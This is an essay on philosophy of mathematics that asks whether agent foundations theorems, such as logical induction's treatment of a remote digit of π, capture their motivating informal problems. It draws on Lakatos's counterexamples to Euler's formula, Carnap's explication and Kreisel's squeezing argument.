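# Whether formal agent foundations theorems capture the informal problems that motivated them

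## Agent foundations and the problems behind its theorems

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means to reason well, choose well and pursue a goal. Most of its researchers want to understand advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that nobody has built yet, and they use tools from logic, probability theory, decision theory and theoretical computer science. They mostly publish definitions and theorems, but they start from informal questions, such as how confident someone should be about a calculation they cannot finish, or when an agent should trust a successor smarter than itself. Researchers have to turn such a question into definitions before they can prove anything, and much of the argument in the field is about that step. Critics often accept that a proof is correct but deny that it answers the original question.

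### A remote digit of π

The natural probability to give the sentence "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" is about 1/10, the same as for each of the other nine possible digits. Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* with almost this question and gives this answer. The digit is fixed, not random, and a short program would print it given enough time. But known methods need at least on the order of n steps to reach the nth digit, so a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^82 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

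Probability theory rules out the natural answer. Yuan lists three axioms for a *coherent* assignment of probabilities to sentences. A trivially true sentence gets probability 1. Logically equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. The probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". Together, these axioms imply that the probabilities of B and "not B" always sum to 1. Let φ be the sentence about the digit. A finite calculation determines each digit of π, so the axioms of arithmetic prove either φ or its negation. If they prove φ, then for anyone certain of those axioms φ is equivalent to a trivial truth, and its probability is 1. If they refute φ, its negation gets 1 and φ gets 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar argument about the 87,653rd digit. If that digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it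 is, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of what implies it. The axioms describe someone who already knows every consequence of what they believe, a condition philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

The usual defence of the axioms, the Dutch book argument, makes things worse. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person should accept given their own probabilities, but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the digit is 3, and someone who assigns 1/10 to each digit sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 3. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket, and the seller is certain to lose 90 cents. By this standard 1/10 was irrational all along, although the bookmaker's only advantage was more computing power. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the case of a remote digit in 1967, and the philosopher Ian Hacking took it up.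 To comply with the theory, a person betting on the digit would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

One repair is to enforce an implication only after someone has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this still leaves open what the probability should be before the proof, which was the original question. Another is to start with probabilities for mathematical statements and update them by Bayes' rule as theorems are proved. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the field's open problems, explains that this fails too, because no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. The reasoner therefore begins without a single correct hypothesis, and its beliefs can swing back and forth as theorems arrive instead of settling.

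*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what a reasoner already knows, but which the reasoner has not worked out. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate it with a ball that enters a box and leaves by one of two chutes. An observer who doesn't know what machinery the box contains has ordinary empirical uncertainty, which looking inside would help resolve. But an observer with the full blueprint may still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to follow. Anyone who predicts how a plan will turn out, or what a piece of software will do, faces some of this logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein expect nearly all the reasoning of a smarter-than-human system to involve it.

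### The field and its questions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, did most of the early work. Its researchers were writing about self-modifying agents by 2013. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) gathered the questions into one programme, with six supporting papers on topics including decision theory, logical uncertainty and corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). In July 2016 MIRI retitled the overview paper "Agent Foundations" to distinguish the programme from a second one on machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that each programme would get about half of the research team's time. *Logical Induction* appeared that September. Independent researchers and academics have since taken up the subject. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024),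 which comes from outside MIRI, builds on the method in *Logical Induction* and calls it the "crown jewel" of writing on logical uncertainty.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain what researchers hope to learn from this work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the whole tree, but describing it makes it possible to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein want the same for intelligence in general. They first want an exact statement of the problem that a system should solve, and later, once there is a system to examine, an explanation of why it solves that problem.

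*Embedded Agency* compares its work to science rather than engineering, and disclaims any direct link between a particular puzzle and a particular AI failure. Its broader concern is that researchers are using the wrong basic concepts to think about agents. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) goes further and concedes that the field does not yet know which mathematical objects it should study. Altair sees no use for experiments in settling this, but a commenter on the essay objected that only experiments could show whether the mathematics maps onto anything real. The concession matters more than this dispute for interpreting the theorems, because a proof can be sound and still concern the wrong object.

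*Embedded Agency* uses two characters to explain the informal problems. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, smaller than it, and made of the same stuff. Existing theory describes Alexei fairly well. The open problems are about Emmy, and the survey sorts them into four overlapping groups.

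*Decision theory* concerns what it means for such an agent to choose. Suppose an agent can take either five dollars or ten. A common way to value each action is to calculate the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. But an agent that knows it will take the ten assigns probability 0 to taking the five, so calculating the value of the five means dividing by zero. Agents that search for proofs about their own actions can do worse. The survey describes one that, given enough time, proves that taking the ten would yield nothing, and so takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic a false condition implies anything.

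*Embedded world-models* concerns how an agent can represent a world too large to fit inside it. This includes logical uncertainty, because a belief has more consequences than any memory can hold. *Robust delegation* concerns an agent that builds a successor or becomes one by learning. The agent cannot check the successor's every move in advance, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than it is. *Subsystem alignment* concerns conflict within a single agent. A search through many possible solutions may find one that pursues its own aim, much as evolution selected for reproduction but produced humans who want many other things.

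### The vocabulary of the theorems

A *definition* specifies what a word applies to. For example, a prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, so 7 is prime and 9 is not. Nobody can prove a definition, though people can find it apt or useless. A *theorem* is a statement proved from definitions and axioms, such as the statement that there are infinitely many primes.

Some theorems assert only that a thing exists. For example, in any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday because there are only 366 possible dates. This argument is an *existence proof*, and it doesn't identify the pair. A *construction* gives a method for finding the pair, such as asking each person in turn, writing down the dates, and stopping at the first repeat. A method can be fully specified and still be impossible to carry out in practice, so it helps to grade methods by the resources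 they require.

A function is *computable* if some program returns the right value for every input after finitely many steps, however many that takes, and *uncomputable* if no such program exists. The function that gives the nth digit of π is computable, even for inputs as large as n = 10^100. For an uncomputable function, consider simple Turing machines, which are idealised computers with an endless tape, two symbols and a small table of rules. Among the one-state machines that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, the longest run lasts 1 step. For two, three, four and five states, the longest runs last 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. These values have been proved, but no program can compute the longest run for every number of states, because it grows faster than any computable function. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent like Alexei, is also uncomputable.

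A problem can be computable and still take too long to solve in practice. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols. A program could try every string of 1,000 binary symbols, but there are 2^1000 of them, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. Complexity theorists therefore ask how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if that number stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^2, and in *exponential time* if it grows like 2^n. When n is 10, n^2 is 100 and 2^n is 1,024; when n is 100, they are 10,000 and about 10^30.

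Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, and a short numeral can name an enormous number. According to the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, Euclid's method can tell whether two 400-digit numbers share a factor in at most 2,000 divisions, whereas factoring one of them by trying every smaller number would take around 10^400. The remote digit of π is another example, since its position, 10^100, takes only 101 digits to write.

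Theorists usually call an algorithm *efficient* if it runs in polynomial time. Aaronson concedes that this label can mislead. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential and one that takes n^10000 steps is polynomial, yet at n = 1,000 the first takes about one step and the second takes 10^30000. Theorists keep the label because the algorithms it describes have so often been the ones that are fast in practice.

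Last, a property may hold *in the limit*. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on tends to 0, and every term after the hundredth is below 0.01. A sequence that equals 1 for its first 10^100 terms and only then follows the same pattern also tends to 0, so we can't infer anything from the limit alone about the terms a person could live to see. Similarly, Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner could be certain of two incompatible claims about a program's output until it finishes running the program, and still be coherent in the limit. An *asymptotic guarantee* is a proof that a property holds eventually or in the limit, with no stated time by which it holds.

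### Problem, bridge and theorem

A result in agent foundations has three parts, though papers do not always keep them separate. The *informal problem* is the question, in ordinary words, that led someone to seek a theorem. The *theorem* is what follows from the formal definitions. The *bridging claim* is that those definitions represent the notions in the informal problem. Only the theorem has a proof. Aaronson's remark about efficiency is an example of how people support a bridging claim. Theorists cannot prove that "polynomial time" means "feasible in practice". They accept it because it has usually held, though they know of exceptions.

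The informal problem in the π example is what probability a reasoner should give to "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" when it has no time to compute the digit. Classical probability theory offers a theorem, that coherent assignments give every provable sentence probability 1, and a bridging claim, that rational belief is coherent belief. The theorem is beyond dispute, but the π example suggests that the bridging claim is false for a reasoner with limited time.

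The phrase "logical uncertainty" covers at least two formal problems about assigning probabilities to logical sentences. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) describe an approach that permits uncomputable probabilities, which can simply be 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one. All the difficulty then lies with sentences the axioms leave undecided, so even a perfect solution would not help with the digit of π, which the axioms do decide. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues instead require their own method to be computable with a bound on its running time, so it might help with the digit.

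*Logical Induction* supplies the best-known theorem of this second kind. A logical inductor is a sequence of probability assignments to logical sentences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an object exists, give an algorithm for one, and show that if late digits of π are hard to predict, the probability it assigns to a given digit being a 7 approaches the natural answer of 1/10 for digits late enough. Applying this result to the original question requires two assumptions that the proof doesn't establish, namely that good reasoning under time limits consists in resisting efficient bettors, and that the 10^100th digit is late enough. On the first, Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their criterion "captures a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts, and they offer as evidence that it implies many properties people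 had separately asked of a good reasoner. This is a real argument for a bridging claim, but it is a different kind of argument from the paper's proofs, and they allow that there is room to disagree about how well the algorithm achieves some of those properties.

A theorem *captures* an informal problem when its bridging claim is true, so that the proof settles the problem or a stated part of it. The question is which of the disputed theorems of agent foundations capture the problems that prompted them, and how much of each problem they capture. Critics object that some constructions are uncomputable or extremely slow, some guarantees hold only in the limit, some assumptions do not match the claims people base on them, and some key words mean less in the proof than in ordinary speech. None of these objections is about a mistake in a proof, so it is unclear whether they refute anything, and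 whether they are counterexamples in the sense used by the philosopher Imre Lakatos in his work on mathematics.

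## Lakatos on how a proved result can still be refuted

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, examines a single conjecture about solids. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proved it in 1811, and other mathematicians spent much of the next century finding exceptions and arguing about them. The four-part essay is a classroom dialogue between a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters, with the real history in the footnotes. Lakatos wrote it against philosophers who identify mathematics with formal systems and so have little to say about how a conjecture changes while people try to prove it.

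### Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that if a polyhedron has V corners (vertices), E edges and F faces, then V − E + F seems always to equal 2. For a cube it is 8 − 12 + 6, and for a pyramid on a square base it is 5 − 8 + 5. Euler tested the formula on many solids and admitted at first that he had no strict proof. The teacher in the dialogue presents a version of Cauchy's three-step proof.

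1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but only a face has gone, so the original total was 2 exactly when the total for the flat network is 1. For the cube, the new total is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals across the faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total alone. The cube's five remaining squares become ten triangles, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
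3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Sometimes one edge disappears with the triangle, so E and F each fall by 1. Otherwise two edges and a vertex disappear, so V falls by 1, E by 2 and F by 1. Neither removal changes the total. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total was 1 throughout.

Each step depends on a *lemma*, an intermediate statement. The first lemma is that every polyhedron will stretch flat once a face is removed. The second is that a new diagonal always creates a new face, and the third is that only two kinds of removal are possible. The pupils doubt all three, and the teacher cheerfully admits to being unsure too. By "proof" the teacher means a thought experiment that suggests "a decomposition of the original conjecture into subconjectures or lemmas", which gives critics more places to attack.

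### Local and global counterexamples

Lakatos calls a case that refutes a lemma a *local counterexample*, and a case that refutes the conjecture itself a *global counterexample*. A case can be either one without being the other.

The cube is a local counterexample to the third lemma. Removing a triangle from the middle of its flat network removes no edge or vertex, so the total drops to 0. The lemma is therefore false, but the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. The teacher repairs the lemma by allowing only triangles on the boundary to be removed. A pupil then removes boundary triangles in an order where removing the eighth also removes two edges but no vertex, and leaves two disconnected pieces. The teacher then claims only that *some* order of removal keeps the total fixed. Another pupil objects that the proof used to contain an instruction and now only asserts that a suitable order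 exists. Lakatos credits H. Reichardt with proving that assertion in 1941.

A cube with a cubical hole inside it is a more serious counterexample because it refutes both the conjecture and the first lemma. It has the vertices, edges and faces of two cubes, so its total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and cutting a face out of either cube does not let the whole surface stretch flat. Simon Lhuilier published this example in 1812–13, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's collection. A picture frame with mitred corners also refutes both, since its total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 and, if inflated, it would become a ring instead of a ball.

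The strangest case is a cylinder. It has three faces (top, bottom and the curved jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Yet it satisfies the lemmas the class has stated so far. If the bottom is removed, the rest will stretch flat. Every diagonal of every face cuts that face in two, trivially, because a face without vertices has no diagonals. The cylinder is therefore a global counterexample but not a local one, which means that the listed lemmas never implied the conclusion. The proof also relied on an unstated assumption, or *hidden lemma*, that diagonals can divide any face into triangles. Once this lemma is on the list, the cylinder refutes it and becomes a local counterexample too. Whether a counterexample is classed as local therefore depends on how carefully people have analysed the proof.

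| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Step 3, if triangles may come off in any order |
| Cube with a cubical hole inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | Step 1 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Step 1 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | Step 1 |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | Step 2 |
| Cube with a square tunnel through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 | Step 2 |
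| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | A hidden lemma |

### What to do with a counterexample

One pupil wants to abandon the conjecture as soon as the hollow cube appears. A simple reading of the philosopher Karl Popper would recommend this, since it holds that a counterexample refutes a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos as already a dissident follower of Popper, because he allows for proofs that do not fully prove and refutations that do not fully refute. Most of the dialogue is about alternatives to abandoning the conjecture.

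*Monster-barring* saves the conjecture by redefining its terms to exclude the counterexample. A pupil called Delta responds to the hollow cube by defining a polyhedron as a surface, so that the cube, which has two surfaces, is two polyhedra. When a classmate joins two tetrahedra along an edge, Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. Delta then excludes the picture frame with another condition, about planes and cross-sections. Lakatos took these definitions from real papers, several of them by Ernest de Jonquières, who was still defending Euler's formula this way in 1890. An exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the dispute and leave nothing to investigate. Richard Baltzer had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1860.

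A similar method, *monster-adjustment*, keeps the awkward object but describes it differently. The "urchin" is a spiky solid whose 12 faces are five-pointed stars, and its total is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. But counting the visible triangles as the faces instead gives 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, for a total of 2. Both counts are right, so the conjecture survives only if people prefer the second description, and wanting to save the conjecture is a poor reason to prefer it.

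*Exception-barring* means accepting the counterexamples and restricting the conjecture to exclude them. A pupil called Beta first claims the formula for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or multiple structure. But a list of exceptions covers only those already found. Lhuilier's list omitted the joined tetrahedra, which Hessel noticed 20 years later. Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, those with no dents. This is safer but excludes far too much, since denting a cube slightly doesn't change how many vertices, edges or faces it has. The teacher's main complaint is that Beta chose both restrictions without looking at the proof.

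Lakatos prefers *lemma-incorporation*, which makes the refuted step of the proof an explicit condition of the theorem. The picture frame will not stretch flat, so the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it will, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. A pupil answers with a small cube standing on a larger one, which is simple but has a total of 3. The formula fails because of the ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube, which stays in one piece when cut from its inner edge to its outer edge. So the teacher now claims that V − E + F = 2 only for simple polyhedra in which any diagonal of a face divides that face in two. The cylinder later exposes the hidden lemma in the same way.

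The proof determines which solids the theorem covers, so a different proof gives a different theorem. Joseph Gergonne's proof of the same conjecture has an observer look in through one transparent face, so it covers only solids whose whole interior is visible from a single face. Cauchy's covers many more. Incorporating lemmas can also make a theorem true but narrow, and later in the dialogue the pupils try to win back the excluded solids. In straightforward cases, their more general formula starts with 2, subtracts 2 for each tunnel and adds 1 for each ring-shaped face. It covers the old exceptions, giving 0 for the picture frame, 3 for the stacked cubes and 2 for the cube with a tunnel, which has two ring-shaped faces.

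### Whether the conjecture was ever false

Late in the dialogue, a pupil called Pi argues that nobody had refuted anything. The people who first stated the conjecture had in mind cubes, prisms, pyramids and perhaps some slightly dented solids, and for those it was true and the proof had no flaw. The critics then engaged in *concept-stretching*, widening the word "polyhedron" to cover things its users had never meant. A careless textbook definition, "a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces", made this easier because it includes the hollow cube. On this account, Delta's ever-longer definitions preserved the concept of a polyhedron rather than shrinking it.

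The other pupils grant much of this but still side with the critics. If everyone had kept to the narrow meaning, they say, Cauchy's proof would have remained beyond doubt and nobody would have learned about tunnels or ring-shaped faces. Lakatos also concedes in a footnote that Pi's history is too neat, since Kepler had described star-shaped polyhedra in 1619. But the logical point still holds, because "all polyhedra satisfy the formula" and "the picture frame does not" are inconsistent only if the picture frame is a polyhedron, and we cannot learn from the proof whether it is.

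Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, complains that Lakatos never explains when the stretching should stop. Most people will accept the picture frame as a polyhedron and hesitate over the cylinder. With no limit, a critic could insist on classifying continuous functions as polyhedra and ask how many faces they have. Currie's best suggestion is that stretching is worthwhile when it leads to interesting new conjectures, but Currie admits this is hardly a satisfactory answer. I think the complaint is fair, but it has more force against a critic who claims to have refuted a conjecture than against one who only wants a better conjecture, because only the first has to show that the new case falls under the words as their users meant them.

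One episode about solids may not be enough to support a general account. Currie gives a second example from Lakatos, also involving Cauchy. Cauchy announced a proof that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is always continuous. Niels Henrik Abel then produced the series sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …. Its partial sums are all continuous, but its limit jumps at φ = π. Abel responded as Beta did, by restricting the theorem to a class of safe cases. In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to the proof and found the missing condition, now called uniform convergence (roughly, that the sums approach their limit at a common rate everywhere). Lakatos later argued that Cauchy had a different conception of the number line, on which the theorem was true, so Pi's question arises here too.

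Larvor (2001), in *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, objects that such refutations are rare in general and almost non-existent in twentieth-century mathematics. This is a serious limit on Lakatos as a historian. Modern mathematicians usually fix their definitions before proving anything, and a theorem about precisely defined objects is much harder to refute with an unexpected counterexample like the cylinder.

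### Formal proofs

A *formal proof* is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a proof. Since every formula must be justified this way, a correct formal proof has no hidden lemmas, and a counterexample like the cylinder cannot work against it.

In *What Does a Mathematical Proof Prove?*, an essay published after his death, Lakatos distinguishes formal proofs from two kinds of informal proof. A *pre-formal* proof belongs to a subject that nobody has yet formalized, and his standard example is Cauchy's thought experiment. A *post-formal* proof is an informal argument about a formal system. One example is Kurt Gödel's proof that some statements of arithmetic are undecidable, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. Both kinds of informal proof concern a subject that people already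 partly understand, and with both there is a risk that someone has overlooked a possibility. A formal proof avoids this risk, but it can be unclear what subject, if any, it is reliable about.

Currie quotes Lakatos's warning, from the same essay, against treating every informal proof as a formal proof with gaps. Lakatos compares this to the mistake of early educationalists who thought of a child as a miniature grown-up. To fill the gaps in Cauchy's argument, someone would have to decide what a polyhedron is, and different decisions lead to different theorems. Hersh (1997), in *Prove—once more and again*, holds that "mathematical proof" has two distinct meanings and that the connection between them is an unsolved problem.

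The dialogue itself reaches this point in its final part. A pupil, tired of endless stretching, translates the whole question into vector algebra, following a proof by Henri Poincaré. Every term is now supposed to be perfectly clear. The classmates then ask whether the translation has kept the meaning of "polyhedron", and according to Currie they never really get an answer. Formalising the proof has moved the doubt from the lemmas to the definitions. (Rudolf Carnap and Georg Kreisel both worked on how to judge such definitions.)

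### Logical and heuristic falsifiers

Lakatos returned to the problem in *A Renaissance of Empiricism in the Recent Philosophy of Mathematics?* (1976). Shaffer (2015), in *Lakatos' Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, explains its central contrast between *Euclidean* and *quasi-empirical* theories. A Euclidean theory starts from axioms known with certainty, so the theorems derived from them must also be true. In a quasi-empirical theory, the axioms are never more than well-tested conjectures, and a false consequence discredits the axioms from which it follows. Lakatos thought that mathematics was quasi-empirical, so he had to explain what could show a mathematical theory to be false.

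One way to refute a proved result is to find a contradiction in the formal theory that proves it. A theory has a *logical falsifier* if it proves both a statement and its negation. Naive set theory, in which every property determines a set, was refuted this way. It allows a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is.

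A consistent theory can still misdescribe its subject. Lakatos proposed that if a formal theory is meant to formalise an informal one, an informal theorem that negates one of the formal theorems counts against the formal theory. He called such an informal theorem a *heuristic falsifier*. Currie notes that Lakatos took an example from formal arithmetic. A system of that kind shows how a formal theory can have a heuristic falsifier without any error in its proofs. The system starts from Peano's axioms, the standard formal axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

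1. Gödel showed how to code every formal proof as a whole number. "No number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from Peano's axioms" is therefore a statement of arithmetic.
2. He also proved that Peano's axioms cannot prove this statement if they are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe they are. It follows that adding its negation as a new axiom creates no contradiction.
3. The enlarged system has a one-line proof that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, because this is now an axiom.
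4. The same system proves that 0 is not such a code, that 1 is not, that 2 is not, and so on for each particular number, since each case takes only a finite check.
5. Informally, the whole numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with nothing else among them. If none of these has a property, then no whole number has it. This contradicts the theorem in step 3.

Logicians call such a system ω-inconsistent. Its theorem in step 3 follows from its axioms, and the axioms don't contradict each other. Some mathematical structures satisfy all of them, but those structures contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest, so the bridging claim that "number" in this system means whole number fails. The joke definition of a polyhedron fails in the same way. It makes "all polyhedra satisfy Euler's formula" provable in a line, but the formula's claim is then no longer about solids.

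A conflict with informal mathematics is not always a reason to reject a formal theory. After the paradoxes, few people would reject a formal set theory merely because it contradicts naive set theory, and Currie reports Lakatos's remark that some thinkers no longer believe in set-theoretic facts at all. Lakatos's partial answer was that conjectures about enormous sets may have consequences in more elementary branches of mathematics, where people know better what is true. A heuristic falsifier is therefore only as strong as the informal knowledge behind it, which in the arithmetic example is about as firm as any we have.

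### Theorems, intuitions and practical failures as falsifiers

In physics, a falsifier is a report of what happened at some place and time. Lakatos denied that mathematics has such falsifiers. Teun Koetsier argued in 1991 that Lakatos never said what takes their place, and that he changed the subject by comparing theories on how much they explain. Shaffer replies that Lakatos had already answered this question in the dialogue, where the falsifiers are imaginary objects in thought experiments. On Shaffer's reading, the 1976 paper is mainly about the structure of mathematical theories and could take the falsifiers for granted.

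Shaffer's reply fits the hollow cube and the picture frame, but I don't think it fully answers Koetsier. An imagined object does not contradict anything until someone makes a statement about it, such as "the picture frame is a polyhedron, and its total is 0". Anyone can check the total with a small calculation, but whether the frame is a polyhedron is a judgement about what the word covers, and Delta disputes that judgement. So each of Lakatos's best-known falsifiers is part theorem and part intuition. He defines heuristic falsifiers only in terms of theorems, which works in arithmetic because nobody seriously disputes which things are whole numbers.

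An intuition alone can sometimes be a falsifier, but people also give up intuitions. It once seemed obvious that a whole must be larger than any of its parts. But if two collections have the same size whenever their members can be paired off, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number n can be paired with 2n. Mathematicians kept this definition of size and dropped the intuition for infinite collections. An intuition about a case has more force when people still hold it after seeing what they would gain by giving it up, and when it concerns something the original question was clearly about.

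Nobody could factor a typical 400-digit number by trying every smaller one, but this doesn't contradict the theorem that the method eventually works, because the theorem doesn't limit how long it takes. This practical failure is closer to what the dialogue calls a *heuristic counterexample*, which Larvor defines as something that is consistent with a theorem but reveals a shortcoming in it, such as a lack of generality. The cube with a tunnel is one for the improved version of Euler's formula, because it satisfies V − E + F = 2 but the theorem doesn't explain why.

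The verdict changes if someone claims that the theorem answers the question of how to factor the large numbers people actually use. That claim is partly about what people and machines can do, so it is not purely mathematical, and Lakatos's reason for excluding events in space and time does not apply to it. A computer that is still running after a century is good evidence that the claim is false.

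## When a formal definition captures an informal notion

A heuristic falsifier can show that a formal definition misses the informal notion behind it. But a definition may still be wrong even if nobody knows of a falsifier, just as Lhuilier's list of exceptions to Euler's formula was incomplete when he published it. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore looked for positive reasons to accept a definition.

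### Explication

Rudolf Carnap thought that philosophers should spend less time analysing vague concepts and more time replacing them with more exact ones, which he called *explication*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, sets out his four criteria. The new concept should be *similar* enough to the old one to be used in its place in the intended context. It should be *exact*, with explicit rules for its use. It should be *fruitful*, helping people to state general laws or prove theorems. If several candidates meet these criteria equally well, the *simplest* is best. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and Carnap allowed some similarity to be given up to better meet the others. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful.

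Carnap's work on confirmation shows what an explication can achieve. Scientists often say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, but Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that some natural assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd conclusion that every statement confirms every other. The assumptions are that every statement confirms itself, and that evidence confirming a claim also confirms anything that follows from the claim and any stronger claim that implies it. Let E and H be two unrelated statements. E confirms itself, so it also confirms the stronger claim "E and H". H follows from "E and H", so E confirms H.

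Carnap solved this by separating two notions of confirmation. In the *absolute* sense, E confirms H if H is probable given E, for example above 0.9. In the *incremental* sense, E confirms H if H is more probable given E than it was before. Suppose someone rolls a die and we learn that the result is even. This raises the probability of a 2 from 1/6 to 1/3, but it lowers the probability of 3 or less from 1/2 to 1/3, even though a 2 implies 3 or less. So incremental confirmation does not always extend to the consequences of a claim. Absolute confirmation does, because a consequence is at least as probable as the claim that implies it, but it does not always extend to stronger claims. Hempel's argument requires confirmation to extend both to consequences and to stronger claims, and neither notion allows both.

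Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. One of Carnap's examples was replacing "warmer", as a report of how things feel, with "higher in temperature". Strawson replied that a theory of temperature does not answer the questions that puzzle people, such as whether an object that feels warm to one person and cold to another is really neither. Carnap responded that many traditional problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, and that they disappear when stated more exactly.

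Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that most commentators have oversimplified Strawson's objection. On Pinder's reading, Strawson thinks that to solve a philosophical puzzle, we must find what is wrong with the reasoning that led to it and explain why that reasoning seemed right. Distinguishing the two notions of confirmation arguably does both, since Hempel's assumptions each sound true in one sense of the word. The concept of temperature does neither for the puzzle about warmth. Strawson's objection therefore succeeds against some explications and fails against others.

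Coherent probability is an exact, simple and very fruitful explication of rational confidence. It differs from the informal notion mainly when someone lacks the time to work out what their beliefs imply. An insurer can usually ignore this difference, but the question of how confident to be about a remote digit of π depends entirely on it. Carnap would not have called this explication incorrect, because he thought explications are only more or less useful for a given purpose. His criteria can give us good reasons to adopt a definition, but a definition can meet them well and still leave a bridging claim false.

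### The squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel thought that we can sometimes prove that an informal notion and a formal one apply to exactly the same things. He presented his main example, which the philosopher Hartry Field later named a *squeezing argument*, at a London conference in 1965. Dean and Kurokawa (2021) reconstruct the argument in *On the methodology of informal rigour*.

The example concerns logical validity in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" range over individual objects. A *structure* for a sentence is a collection of objects and a choice of which objects the sentence's names refer to and which objects its predicates apply to. Informally, a sentence is logically valid if it is true in all structures whatsoever. "If someone loves everyone, then everyone is loved by someone" is valid, but its converse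 is false when the objects are the whole numbers and "loves" means "is greater than". Every number has some number greater than it, but no number is greater than all of them.

Logicians have two exact notions to compare with this informal one. A sentence is *derivable* if the standard rules of proof produce it from no premises. It is *model-theoretically valid* if it is true in every structure whose objects form a set. This second definition leaves out some structures, because some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets. Kreisel's argument rules out the possibility that a sentence is true in every structure the definition covers but false in one of these larger ones.

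1. Every derivable sentence is informally valid. Each rule of proof preserves truth whatever the sentences are about, so a chain of such rules does too.
2. Every informally valid sentence is model-theoretically valid. If a sentence is true in all structures, then it is true in those whose objects form a set.
3. Every model-theoretically valid sentence is derivable. This is the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929.
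4. These three steps form a circle, so the same sentences are derivable, informally valid and model-theoretically valid.

Only step 3 is a theorem in the ordinary sense. The other two steps rely on our understanding of the informal notion, but they assume much less about it than a direct claim that informal validity *is* model-theoretic validity. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) gives a version that assumes even less. Its second step is only that an informally valid argument has no counterexample among the whole numbers, like the one about "greater than" above. The proof of the completeness theorem also shows that any argument without such a counterexample is provable.

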